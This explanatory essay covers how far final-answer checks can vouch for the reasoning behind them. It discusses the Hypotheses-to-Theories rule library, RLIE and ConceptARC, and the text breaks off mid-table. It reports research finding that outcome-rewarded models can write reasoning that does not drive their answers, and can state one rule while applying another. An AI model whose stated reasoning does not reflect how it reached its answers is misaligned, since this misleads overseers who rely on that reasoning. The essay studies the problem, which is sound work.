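# What a correct final answer shows about the reasoning steps behind it

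## What a final-answer check can show

In a final-answer check, a person or program compares the answer at the end of a piece of reasoning with the known correct answer and ignores everything written before it. Examiners mark multiple-choice papers this way, and many automatic systems use the same method to test and train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers also call the method outcome-based verification.

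In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes a series of intermediate steps before it answers. A final-answer check ignores this series, which can be long. Many of the steps apply a rule. A rule is a general statement that the solver can use again on other problems, such as "father's daughter is sister". "Jeanna is Lee's sister" is not a rule, because it is a fact about one family. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses "rule" for any intermediate step that can be reused across examples, which is looser than the meaning in logic.

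A solution is sound when every rule in it is correct and every step follows. Checking this requires a step check, also called process verification, which examines each step on its own merits. A final-answer check doesn't examine the steps, so it can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a whole solution that passes even though at least one of its steps or rules is wrong. A false negative is an individual rule or step that is correct but loses credit because the final answer was wrong.

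### Why developers check answers and not steps

Researchers check final answers mostly because doing so takes few resources. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing final answers as efficient, inexpensive and fully automated, while step-by-step review by people takes far more resources. Zhu and colleagues used a simple program to check answers to questions about family trees. It takes the last sentence of the model's output and looks for the correct word in it. Only whole words count, so "grandmother" does not pass for "mother", and an output with more than one answer always counts as wrong. The program runs on thousands of solutions without anyone reading them.

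Reasoning steps are harder to label than final answers. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, built a test set that records whether the text given to a model supports each step of its reasoning. The set has 437 solutions with 2,044 steps. Four trained annotators worked in pairs, both members of a pair labelled every step independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements after talking to both. The questions tested reading and logic and were chosen to avoid complex arithmetic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, hired experts to score mathematical proofs and found that the burden grows with the difficulty of the problems, because harder problems bring subtler errors. People also make mistakes with very simple rules. The appendix to the family-tree paper gives "daughter's uncle is brother" in one example prompt and, wrongly, "daughter's uncle is mother" in another.

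Developers use the same easy comparison to score models and to train them. In filtering, a developer generates many solutions or rules and keeps only those that pass a check. Zhu and colleagues fill a library of rules this way, and a method called STaR repeatedly filters a model's own solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns a reward when its output passes an automatic check, usually of the final answer. Shao and colleagues call this the conventional approach in mathematics. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe RLVR as a standard part of post-training, the stage at which developers turn a general text predictor into a finished product. Comparing final answers doesn't work for proofs, which have no final number to compare.

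### The logic in both directions

If every rule in a solution is correct, every step follows, and the solver has read the question properly, then the solution is sound and its answer must be right. A wrong answer therefore shows that the solution was unsound, unless the answer key is wrong. But an unsound solution can also produce a right answer, so inferring soundness from a right answer is a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. Someone makes the same mistake if they see a wet street and conclude that it has rained, when a street-cleaning lorry may have just gone by.

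Aristotle argues in *Prior Analytics* that true premises cannot yield a false conclusion, but false premises can yield a true one. In his example, every stone is an animal and every man is a stone, so every man is an animal. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but both premises are false. Aristotle adds that such a conclusion is true only "in respect to the fact, not to the reason", which is close to a definition of a false positive in a final-answer check.

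A correct answer is still evidence, because it excludes every set of rules that would have led to a different answer. But it doesn't show which of the remaining sets was used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a similar example, in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total excludes six oranges but leaves open one orange with eight apples, two oranges with six apples, and several other combinations.

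A wrong final answer shows that something in the reasoning behind it is wrong, but not where the error is. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1954), a text that dates back to 1914. A physicist cannot derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also needs other laws and assumptions about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of the hypothesis, laws and assumptions is false, but not which. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the source of the illness from symptoms of the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and inspect the wheels one by one to find the broken one. Anyone who has a wrong final answer and a list of the rules behind it is in the doctor's position, while a step check examines each part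 separately, as the watchmaker does.

A guess about which assumption made a prediction fail can be right or wrong, as two astronomy examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept the mechanics, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path. Astronomers again kept the mechanics and proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

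### One wrong rule in a family tree

The questions that Zhu and colleagues used make a convenient small laboratory, because each solution consists of a few short rules. A question gives a path of relations from one person to another, and the solver merges the relations from the left, two at a time, until one is left. Take a path from Tom to Ruth that runs father, daughter, mother: Ruth is the mother of the daughter of Tom's father. A sound solution says that father's daughter is sister, which leaves sister, mother; then that sister's mother is mother. Ruth is Tom's mother. (The puzzle takes no notice of half-siblings.)

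Now suppose the solver uses a wrong rule, that father's daughter is brother. The path shrinks to brother, mother. The solver then correctly reduces brother's mother to mother, so the answer is again "mother". The first step got the sibling's sex wrong, but this didn't affect the answer because a brother and a sister have the same mother. If the path had ended at the daughter, the same wrong rule would have given "brother" where the answer key has "sister", and the check would have caught the error.

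Conversely, a correct rule can end up in a failed solution, but only if another rule in the solution is wrong. Suppose another solver correctly says that a father's daughter is a sister, then says that a sister's mother is an aunt. The second rule is false and makes the final answer wrong.

| Path | Rules applied | Answer | Correct answer | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father, daughter, mother | father's daughter is brother (wrong); brother's mother is mother (correct) | mother | mother | pass |
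| father, daughter | father's daughter is brother (wrong) | brother | sister | fail |
| father, daughter, mother | father's daughter is sister (correct); sister's mother is aunt (wrong) | aunt | mother | fail |

If a developer had only the two longer questions and judged each rule by whether the solution that used it reached the correct answer, they would keep "father's daughter is brother" and discard "father's daughter is sister".

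The example is less contrived than it may look. A brother and a sister share their parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles, and the children of either are nephews and nieces. The wrong rule therefore doesn't change the answer on almost any path that continues from the daughter to another blood relative. In the prompt that Zhu and colleagues wrote for these questions, two of the five worked examples contain the pair father, daughter. One continues to an aunt and the other to a sister, so a solver with the wrong rule would get both right.

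### How an unsound solution passes

The family tree contains a compensating error, which is a wrong step whose effect a later step removes. The later step was correct in that case, but it can also be a second mistake. Asked for 3 × 14 − 2, a solver may write that 3 × 14 is 44 and that 44 − 2 is 40, which is the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues asked people to look for false positives in model-written mathematics, and their instructions include calculation errors that other errors may offset. Their definition differs slightly from the strict one. Annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they counted a solution as a false positive if it jumped to the result without essential steps.

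A wrong rule can also produce correct answers without any errors cancelling, if it agrees with the right rule on the test inputs. Zhu and colleagues gave models sums in base 16, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. Ordinary decimal addition gives 64 for 23 + 41, which is also correct in base 16. For 26 + 44 it gives 70, but the correct base-16 answer is 6A. The two methods give the same answer unless a column adds up to ten or more, so a final-answer check can detect the wrong rule only if the test includes such sums. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, tended to fall back on decimal rules even when its prompt contained the correct ones.

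Some answers are easy to guess. A coin flip gets half of all yes/no questions right, whatever reasoning accompanies the answer. A blind guess almost never succeeds on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers often use as a test, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But most guesses are not blind. A solver may notice that the answer should be small, or symmetrical, or one of the numbers in the question. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check mathematics and engineering solutions, includes a flawed derivation that reaches the correct answer by coincidence. A program that checks only the final answer accepts it.

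Finally, the solver may not have used the rule that it wrote down. This problem is specific to reasoning in words, where the text may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Yu and colleagues tested for it by cutting a model's reasoning short at every point and forcing an answer there. If the full reasoning matters, an early cut should change how probable the model's final answer is. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a final-answer reward on 40 puzzle tasks. On 18 of them, the score for the influence of the reasoning ended below 0.1, where 0 means that the cut made no difference. In effect, the model's answer to these tasks was fixed before it began to write the reasoning. The proportion may not carry over to large models on hard problems, because three billion parameters is tiny by current standards and models can often learn to do these tasks directly. When a solver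 doesn't use the rule it wrote, a correct answer is not evidence for or against that rule.

### How a correct rule gets the blame

The conditions for a false negative are more mundane.

- Another rule in the same solution is wrong. This is the last row of the table, and it becomes more of a problem as solutions get longer. If a solution uses ten rules and one of them is false, nine correct rules share its failure.
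- The solver states a correct rule and slips in applying it, for instance by dropping a relation from the path. Zhu and colleagues went through model errors by hand and put 65% of those on family-tree questions down to incorrect rules. For base-16 sums the figure was 81%. The remaining errors, roughly a third and a fifth, had other causes.
- The answer key is wrong, or the program misreads the answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an inspection of five automatic checkers for mathematics. One of them lost the exponent from a², and another, which the team kept, can still misjudge unusual formatting or problems with several answers. *PRIME* has a program that rejects "4pi" because the key has "4π".
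- The rule holds only sometimes. A grandmother's daughter can be one's mother or one's aunt, as Zhu and colleagues note. Whoever writes "grandmother's daughter is mother" will be right in some families and wrong in others, with nothing in the path to tell them apart.

Misreading can also make a program accept a wrong answer. For example, one that drops exponents from both the answer and the key would accept a³ where the key has a².

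Pham and colleagues also found solutions in which the source text supported every step but the final answer was wrong. A filter on final answers discards these along with the nonsensical ones.

### How probable a sound solution is, given a right answer

A right answer does not prove that a solution is sound. In practice, it is more useful to know the probability that a solution is sound given that it passes the answer check. This depends on three numbers: s, the share of all solutions that are sound, whether or not they pass; c1, the chance that a sound solution passes; and c0, the chance that an unsound one passes. By the definition of soundness, c1 should be 1, but wrong answer keys and misread answers make it slightly lower.

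Among all solutions, a share s·c1 is sound and passes. A share (1−s)·c0 is unsound and passes. The probability that a solution is sound, given that its answer is right, is the sound part of everything that passes:

P(sound, given a right answer) = s·c1 / (s·c1 + (1−s)·c0)

This is Bayes' rule for two possibilities. With s = 0.6, c1 = 0.95 and c0 = 0.1, 600 of every 1,000 solutions are sound. Of these, 570 pass, along with 40 of the 400 unsound ones, so 570 of the 610 right answers, or 93%, come from sound solutions. The table adds a yes/no question, where an unsound solution has an even chance of reaching the right answer, and a hard problem that only one solver in ten reasons through properly. All the numbers are illustrative.

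| Case (c1 = 0.95 throughout) | s | c0 | Sound and right, of 1,000 | Unsound and right, of 1,000 | Probability of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hard to guess | 0.6 | 0.1 | 570 | 40 | 0.93 |
| Yes/no question | 0.6 | 0.5 | 570 | 200 | 0.74 |
| Hard problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95 | 90 | 0.51 |

On the hard problem, a right answer makes sound reasoning only slightly more likely than not, even though the answer is no easier to guess than in the top row and the check is just as good. In both cases, a pass multiplies the odds of soundness by c1/c0, which is 9.5. Those odds start at 3 to 2 in the top row but at 1 to 9 on the hard problem, where a pass brings them only to about even. A pass therefore gives the least assurance on the problems solvers are worst at, which are also the ones for which developers most want new training material.

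The formula applies to whole solutions. A single rule in a solution that passes is more likely to be correct than the whole solution is to be sound. Even in the false positive about Tom and Ruth, one of the two rules was correct. A similar formula applies to wrong answers. In the top row, 360 of the 390 solutions that fail are unsound, so a solution with a wrong answer has a 92% probability of being unsound. Knowing this probability does not help to find the faulty rule.

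Realistic values for c0 are high. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to look for defects in 1,920 solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2026, all written by another model, nemotron-3-super. The final answer was right in 1,536 solutions. The panel flagged a defect of at least minor severity in 877, of which 505 had the right answer. If we count flagged solutions as unsound and the rest as sound, s is about 0.54, c1 about 0.99 and c0 about 0.58, and a solution with a right answer has a 0.67 probability of being sound. Guessing cannot explain such a high c0, because each problem has a thousand possible answers. The solutions averaged about 13,000 tokens (word fragments), which is long enough to include mistakes that later steps correct or never rely on.

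The 0.67 is uncertain, partly because the flags are judgements by models. On a set of competition problems with human labels, a panel of mostly the same models was right about roughly four in five of the steps it flagged, and it missed a quarter of the real errors. The definition of a defect matters even more. Solutions with right answers had an average of 0.17 defects that the panel rated fatal, so at most 17% of them had one or more. If only fatal defects count, at least 83% of the right answers come from acceptable solutions. The choice between the two figures depends on how much sloppiness a sound solution may contain, which is a matter of judgement.

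The human labels in *GRACE* give a similar c0. Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% reached the correct answer, about the same rate as in the table's yes/no row. This figure is probably also too high, because the test set consists of solutions that model judges had disagreed on, and a step counts as unsupported if it uses knowledge from outside the text, even when that knowledge is true.

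More questions help only if a wrong rule can lead to a wrong answer on them. If a solver applies the same rules to two yes/no questions, and luck on one is independent of luck on the other, two right answers raise the probability in the middle row from 0.74 to 0.84. But "father's daughter is brother" leads to the right answer on both the path to the mother and the path to the aunt for the same reason, not by luck, so a hundred more questions of that kind would add almost no evidence. The question that stops at the daughter is a better test than all of them. It involves a single rule, so a wrong answer also shows which rule to drop, provided that the answer key is right and the solver did not slip.

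## Rules kept because they led to right answers: Hypotheses-to-Theories

If a question involves only one rule, a wrong answer shows which rule to drop, but most questions involve several. Zhu and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a method called Hypotheses-to-Theories (HtT). They had a language model answer thousands of questions, recorded how often the solutions that used each rule reached the right answer, and kept the rules with a good record. They published the method in 2023 and revised the paper in December 2024. The paper used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so its accuracy figures are out of date. But it also lists the rules that the method kept, so readers can check them for errors.

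HtT is meant to deal with hallucinated rules, which are false generalisations that a model states as fluently as true ones. Zhu and colleagues compare them to scientific hypotheses. Astronomers once believed that the sun goes round the earth, until later evidence disproved it. A model can likewise propose any rule, provided that an experiment later removes the false ones, and in HtT that experiment is a check of the final answer.

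### How a rule enters the library

In the first of the method's two stages, induction, the model solves about 2,000 training questions with known answers. Its prompt contains a few worked examples that state a rule at every deduction ("father's daughter is sister"), and the model imitates them. A simple program then extracts every sentence of this form from each solution. For addition, it extracts every equation that sums numbers or capital letters.

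Each rule r needs two counters. One, n(r), records how often the rule appears in the training solutions. The other, c(r), records how many of those appearances were in solutions with the right final answer. The first counter is the rule's coverage, and the ratio of the two is its confidence:

confidence(r) = c(r) / n(r)

A rule enters the library if its coverage is at least k and its confidence is at least p. Both measures come from rule mining, the search for regularities in data such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter". Zhu and colleagues tried values of 2 and 3 for k and of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for p, and chose the combination that worked best. For GPT-4, k was always 2, while p was 0.7 for family trees, 0.5 for sums in base 16, and 0.3 for sums in bases 11 and 9. A threshold of 0.3 is lax, since it admits a rule even if two out of three solutions that used it were wrong.

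In Hypotheses-to-Theories, nobody checks the rules themselves. According to the paper, they "can be verified from the ground truth answers", which assumes that a right answer makes every rule used to reach it likely to be correct.

Suppose the model writes the wrong rule from Tom's family tree, that a father's daughter is a brother, in ten training solutions. Four of them end at the daughter and fail, while six continue to a shared relative and pass. The rule then has a coverage of 10 and a confidence of 0.6. It would stay out of the library under GPT-4's threshold of 0.7, but would get in under the threshold of 0.3 used for GPT-3.5 on the same questions.

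In the second stage, deduction, the library goes into the prompt, and the model must look up a rule at each step instead of inventing one. GPT-4 was bad at finding the right rule in a list of several hundred, so Zhu and colleagues sorted the rules into groups by hand and had the model write the group's labels before copying out the rule. For a sum, the labels were whether there is a carry, the first digit, and the second digit.

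### How much the libraries helped

The family-tree questions come from the CLUTRR dataset. The training questions had paths of two or three relations, and the test questions had paths of two to ten. For addition, the model learned rules from two-digit sums and was tested on sums of up to four digits. The table gives accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and five worked examples. Each figure is an average over the lengths tested and, for addition, also over bases 16, 11 and 9.

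| Model | Questions | No library | Its own library | GPT-4's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Family trees | 50.6% | 64.3% | – |
| GPT-4 | Addition | 57.4% | 78.4% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Family trees | 21.2% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Addition | 20.8% | 24.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4 got 99.1% of the sums right in ordinary base 10, so it could add in columns. In the other bases it lacked the right table of sums, and the library supplied one. On family trees, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's library did almost as well as GPT-4 without a library, so a library can evidently pass from one model to another, along with any mistakes in it.

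In one printed example, the path from Christine to Nicole runs mother, son, sister, grandmother. Without the rule library, the model reduced this to sister, grandmother and then wrongly identified a sister's grandmother as a great-grandmother. With the library, it copied the rule "sister's grandmother is grandmother" and got the answer right.

The library also reduced the number of false rules, which Zhu and colleagues had found contributed to most of the errors. Without the library, 22 of 100 base-16 solutions went wrong at least partly because of a false rule, compared with 3 with it. On family trees the number fell less, from 34 to 22. Another 14 family-tree solutions failed with the library because the model picked a true rule that did not fit the step, when the library lacked the right rule or the model could not find it.

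To test whether the content of the rules mattered, the researchers replaced the conclusion of every rule with a random one. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 9.9% on family trees and 23.7% on addition, far below its results with no library. The model therefore follows the rules in its prompt, and most of the rules in the real libraries must be correct, or they would have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

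The gain in accuracy is only a rough measure of how good the rules are. When the rules were in random order and had no labels, accuracy rose by 6.5 points on family trees and 9.8 on addition, compared with 13.7 and 21.0 when they were sorted and labelled. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on the sorting and labelling. A library can also raise accuracy considerably even if some of its rules are false.

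### The wrong rules that got through

Because the correct rules of arithmetic are known, Zhu and colleagues could compare each addition library with a reference list of the rules a perfect solver would have needed for the training sums. Precision is the share of the library that appears on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that appears in the library. The number of wrong rules follows from the precision.

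| GPT-4's library | Rules | Precision | Wrong rules | Recall | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 16 | 413 | 98.5% | about 6 | 92.2% | 0.5 |
| Base 11 | 220 | 90.5% | about 21 | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Base 9 | 124 | 99.2% | about 1 | 85.5% | 0.3 |

Most of the rules are right, which is a respectable result for a filter that never looks at a rule. The six wrong ones in base 16 have something in common:

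- 3 + D = 16 (correct: 10)
- 7 + 9 = 16 (correct: 10)
- 9 + 7 = 16 (correct: 10)
- 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 (correct: F)
- 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 (correct: 10)
- 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 (correct: 13)

The extra 1 in the last three is a carry from the previous column. All six are ordinary decimal sums, with D standing for thirteen. The library also includes the correct version of each, so it contains both 7 + 9 = 10 and 7 + 9 = 16.

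It is odd that such a rule was kept, because every column in column addition supplies a digit of the answer, so a wrong sum cannot drop out as the brother did on the way to Tom's mother. Yet 7 + 9 = 16 must have appeared in solutions with right answers, or its confidence would have been zero. Judging from the list of rules, the model most likely added 7 and 9 in decimal and then converted sixteen to 10 before it wrote down the digits, which would be a compensating error. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the models tend to convert numbers to decimal, add them and convert back when the prompt contains no worked examples.

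In one printed solution, the model added F55 and 85E without converting a decimal sum to base 16. It wrote 5 + E = 19 and used the 9 as the last digit of its answer. The base-16 sum is 13, so the digit should have been 3. This solution fails the final-answer check, and in training it would have counted against the decimal rule. The check can catch a decimal sum only when the model does not convert it.

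If this explanation is right, 7 + 9 = 16 was a true statement about decimal numbers where the model wrote it, and became false when a program copied it into a list of rules for base 16. Zhu and colleagues expected the coverage threshold to remove anything the program extracted by mistake. But the threshold only removes rare equations, and a model that often adds in decimal will write the same one repeatedly.

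Base 11 has the same problem on a larger scale. Its library contains about twenty contradictory pairs, such as 2 + 9 = 10 and 2 + 9 = 11, or A + A = 19 and A + A = 20. The wrong result is again the decimal sum, which in this base is just one higher than the correct one. Longer sums are more likely to involve one of these pairs. If the digits are random, about a third of four-digit sums in base 11 include at least one column for which the library offers two results, compared with about one in twenty in base 16. The prompt lists the rules without their confidence, so it gives the model no basis for choosing between them. GPT-4's accuracy on four-digit sums in base 11 was 46.2% both with and without the library, but the test included only about 26 such sums, so the result may be chance.

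Missing rules are harder to explain than wrong ones. The base-16 library has 6 + 1 = 7 but not 1 + 6 = 7, which counts as a separate rule. The filter may have discarded it because errors in another column made the answers wrong, or it may rarely have appeared in the training sums. The 92.2% recall means that about one needed rule in thirteen is missing, but it doesn't show why.

### Rules that are true in some families

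The family-tree library has 98 rules but no precision score, because many of the rules hold only sometimes. One is "grandmother's daughter is aunt", though she may be the mother. Another is "grandson's father is son", though he may be a son-in-law. To enter the library, such a rule had to lead to the right answer in roughly 70% of the solutions that used it, so the library lists the more common case as if it were the only one.

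This is partly useful. Someone checking the rule by itself would have to reject it as invalid, while its confidence roughly shows how often it works on these puzzles. A solver who has to give one answer does well to choose the most likely one. But the library leaves out the percentage and states the rule in the same form as "father's father is grandfather", which has no exceptions.

The entry "step-daughter's grandmother is mother" is stranger. A man's step-daughter is his wife's child from another relationship, so her grandmothers are his mother-in-law and the mother of the child's father, not his own mother. The model may have reduced "wife's daughter" to "step-daughter" where the puzzle required "daughter", and then treated her as a daughter anyway. That would make the entry another compensating error, but this too is an inference.

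### A rule on paper and a different one in use

Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on the List Functions dataset. Each task shows lists of numbers before and after some operation, and the model must infer the operation and apply it to new lists. Each rule describes the whole operation, so no other rules can introduce errors or cancel out its own. A rule's confidence might therefore be expected to be a good guide to whether it is correct.

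In one task, the correct rule was to swap the first and fourth elements, which turns 4, 7, 2, 9 into 9, 7, 2, 4. Several wordings of this rule have a confidence of 1.0, but so does "swap the first three elements". On any reading, that rule leaves the fourth element where it is, so it cannot have produced the right answers. The model must have written one rule and applied another. In a different task, the correct output was always the same list of ten numbers. The rule "Return a predefined list regardless of the input" has a confidence of 1.0, although it doesn't specify the list. The model presumably took the numbers from the examples.

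A correct rule can also score badly. One of the harder tasks was to repeat each number as many times as its tens digit, so that 23, 7, 41 becomes 23, 23, 41, 41, 41, 41. The library has this rule in two wordings. "List each element as many times as its tens digit" has a confidence of 0.5, and "replicate each element in the list by the number of its tens digit" has 0.13. The two wordings mean the same thing, so the difference in scores can only come from how well the model carried them out. Most scores in this dataset are multiples of an eighth, so 0.13 probably means one right answer in eight.

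| Rule that GPT-4 wrote | Correct operation | Is the rule right? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the first three elements | Swap elements 1 and 4 | no | 1.0 |
| List each element as many times as its tens digit | The same | yes | 0.5 |
| Return the last non-zero element | Use the first number, N, to pick element N + 1 | no | 0.5 |
| Replicate each element by the number of its tens digit | The same | yes | 0.13 |

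No threshold can separate the right rules from the wrong ones in this table. A p low enough to admit both wordings of the tens-digit rule admits every rule in the table. Zhu and colleagues set p to 0.1 here and k to 1, so a rule could enter after a single appearance. They could hardly set k higher, because the model seldom phrases an operation the same way twice. For example, the simple task of putting a 9 at the front of the list and a 7 at the end has fifteen entries that differ only in wording. Because the counters compare text, these count as fifteen separate rules, each with very little evidence.

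### How companion rules share the blame

In family trees and sums, most rules appear with others, and a single failure counts against all of them. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose a correct rule always appears with m companion rules, each of which is right with probability q, independently of the others. Suppose also that the solver makes no other slips and that no error is compensated for. Then the answer is right only if all the companions are, and the expected confidence of the correct rule is

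q^m

With q = 0.8, the rule's score is 0.8 with one companion, 0.41 with four and 0.13 with nine. The rule is correct in each case, and its score falls only because it has more companions. With nine, it would fail the lowest threshold that Zhu and colleagues tried for these questions.

Some unsound solutions do reach the right answer. Let g be the probability that a solution with at least one wrong rule does so. A correct rule now has an expected confidence of q^m + (1 − q^m)·g, and a wrong rule has g, since every solution that contains it is unsound. The difference between them is

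q^m · (1 − g)

| Companion rules (q = 0.8) | Correct rule, g = 0 | Correct rule, g = 0.1 | Wrong rule, g = 0.1 | Difference at g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Correct rules still score higher on average than incorrect ones, but the gap shrinks quickly as solutions get longer, and a threshold p that suits short solutions is far too strict for long ones. When a rule is used with one other rule, any p between 0.1 and 0.8 separates correct rules from incorrect ones, but when it is used with nine others, p has to lie between 0.10 and 0.22.

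These figures are somewhat pessimistic because real errors tend to cluster. A solver who slips into decimal arithmetic in one column will probably do so in the next, so the wrong rules appear together and fewer correct rules end up in solutions with wrong answers. But GPT-4's results suggest that the basic problem is real. Without a library, it answered only 20% of the questions correctly on paths of ten relations, which take nine reductions. If the researchers had collected rules from such paths, the average confidence would have been about 0.2, and most correct rules would probably have been left out of the library.

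### What better settings repair

Short training questions are the method's best defence against keeping wrong rules. A path of two relations involves only one rule, so a wrong answer can be traced to that rule, and no later step can repair a mistake. A path of three relations involves two rules. Two-digit sums have two columns, so each rule is used alongside one other. The method learns rules from problems in the top row of the table and applies them to problems in the bottom row. The drawback is that a rule which only comes up on longer paths is never tested properly, and some of the gaps in the family-tree library may have arisen this way.

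More examples and a higher minimum coverage make it less likely that a wrong rule is kept by luck. Suppose a wrong rule's solutions reach the right answer one time in ten. If the rule appears three times, it has a 27% chance of at least one right answer, which would be enough to pass the 0.3 threshold used in bases 11 and 9 and enter the library. If it appears twenty times, its chance of reaching the threshold drops to about 1%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training examples. In bases 16 and 9, 100 examples were enough to beat the model without a library, while base 11 and the family trees needed at least 500.

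Raising the minimum confidence removes rules that seldom lead to right answers, but it also removes correct rules that are used alongside unreliable ones. The base 11 library, with a threshold of 0.3, had the highest recall of the three libraries and the lowest precision. The threshold cannot fully explain this, because the base 9 library had the same threshold and only one wrong rule.

None of this helps against a wrong rule that reliably leads to right answers. If GPT-4 always converted sixteen to 10 after writing 7 + 9 = 16, the rule "7 + 9 = 16" would have a confidence close to 1, no matter how many sums the model solved.

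The filter also cannot keep a rule that the model never proposed. The number of discovered rules grew with the number of examples in bases 16 and 11, but stopped growing in base 9. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 could not find some of the rules at all.

A program could resolve the contradictory pairs fairly easily by finding sums that have two different results in the library and deleting the rule with the lower confidence. It wouldn't need any more answers to do this. In base 16 this would remove all six wrong rules, provided the correct versions had higher confidence. The method would be less suitable for family trees, where a grandmother's daughter can be either a mother or an aunt.

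### Weighing the rules together

HtT scores each rule on its own, although the answers depend on several rules. Later methods have tried to separate the rules' contributions. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) surveys this field and divides it into generating, applying and validating hypotheses. HtT does all three in a single pass, since the solution that proposes a rule also applies it and provides the evidence for it.

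Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate the three in *RLIE*. Their tasks are yes/no judgements about texts, such as whether a hotel review is fake or which of two tweets more people shared. A language model reads twenty examples and proposes five rules in plain English, such as "headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity". The model then applies each rule separately to every training example, recording +1 if the rule points to yes, −1 if it points to no, and 0 if it doesn't apply. The method discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the examples.

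The next step replaces HtT's counters with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes or no from several pieces of evidence. It computes

P(yes) = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ)

where z₁ to zₘ are the verdicts of the m rules on an example, β₁ to βₘ are their weights, b is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method chooses all the weights at once so that the predictions fit the known answers, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The weight of a rule therefore depends on what it adds to the others. If two rules always agree, they cannot both take full credit.

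After each round, the model receives the twenty examples on which the weighted rules did worst, and revises the rules or proposes new ones. The library never holds more than ten rules. On the tweets, one run began with a rule about novelty and urgency, which soon had a weight of zero. Two rounds later, a rule about an authentic personal voice had the largest weight, and accuracy had risen from 62.5% to 70.0%.

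Yang and colleagues also compared the regression with HtT's method of putting the library's rules in a prompt and letting the model decide. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the regression classified 70.9% of the reviews correctly and the prompt 65.7%. For recognising AI-written text, the figures were 90.7% and 89.6%. Adding the weights to the prompt did not help in general, and on the AI-written texts it reduced accuracy to 85.2%. If that result carries over to arithmetic, which is far from certain, printing a confidence next to 7 + 9 = 10 and 7 + 9 = 16 might not help a model choose between them.

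A rule's weight still measures how well the rule predicts answers. A false rule that happens to correlate with the right answers receives a positive weight, and Yang and colleagues warn of rules that reflect biases or accidental correlations in the data. A true rule can also have a weight of zero because another rule already covers the same cases.

The method also relies on each rule making its own prediction of the final answer. "Father's daughter is sister" doesn't predict the answer for the path from Tom to Ruth. It only shortens the path, and nobody has recorded what the shortened path should be. One could instead use regression to predict whether a solution succeeds from the rules that appear in it. Suppose a correct rule appears in ten solutions. Six of them also contain a wrong rule and fail, and the other four succeed. The correct rule has a confidence of only 0.4, but the regression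 would attribute the failures to the wrong rule, because solutions with the correct rule fail only when the wrong one is also present. This works only if the two rules don't always appear together. The regression would also miss "father's daughter is brother" if that rule appeared only on paths that continue to a relative the brother and sister share, because all those solutions would succeed.

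## Written rules compared with answers: ConceptARC

Hypotheses-to-Theories and RLIE both score a rule by the answers it leads to. To measure how often a right answer comes with a wrong rule, someone has to grade the answer and the rule separately. Researchers, mostly at the Santa Fe Institute, did this in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles. A program can check the answers, and people can read the rules.

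*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced the puzzles, which follow the format of ARC, a collection that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same transformation turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the transformation from these pairs and apply it to a test grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right, so a random guess will almost certainly fail.

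ConceptARC covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten handmade puzzles with three test grids apiece, which makes 480 test grids. Moskvichev and colleagues wanted many variants because a solver can get one counting puzzle right without counting, but is unlikely to get ten different ones right that way. They acknowledge that a few puzzles still allow shortcuts, such as those where the right answer is a copy of the test grid.

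### One puzzle, two rules

In one puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the output is a single cell with the colour of the middle one. OpenAI's model o3 wrote this rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a rule to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by number, and take the second smallest. That rule also fits all the demonstrations and gave the right answer for the test grid.

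Colours have numbers here because models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Blue is 1, green is 3 and orange is 7. The made-up lines below show when the two rules agree.

| Line of cells | Digits | Middle cell | Second-smallest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
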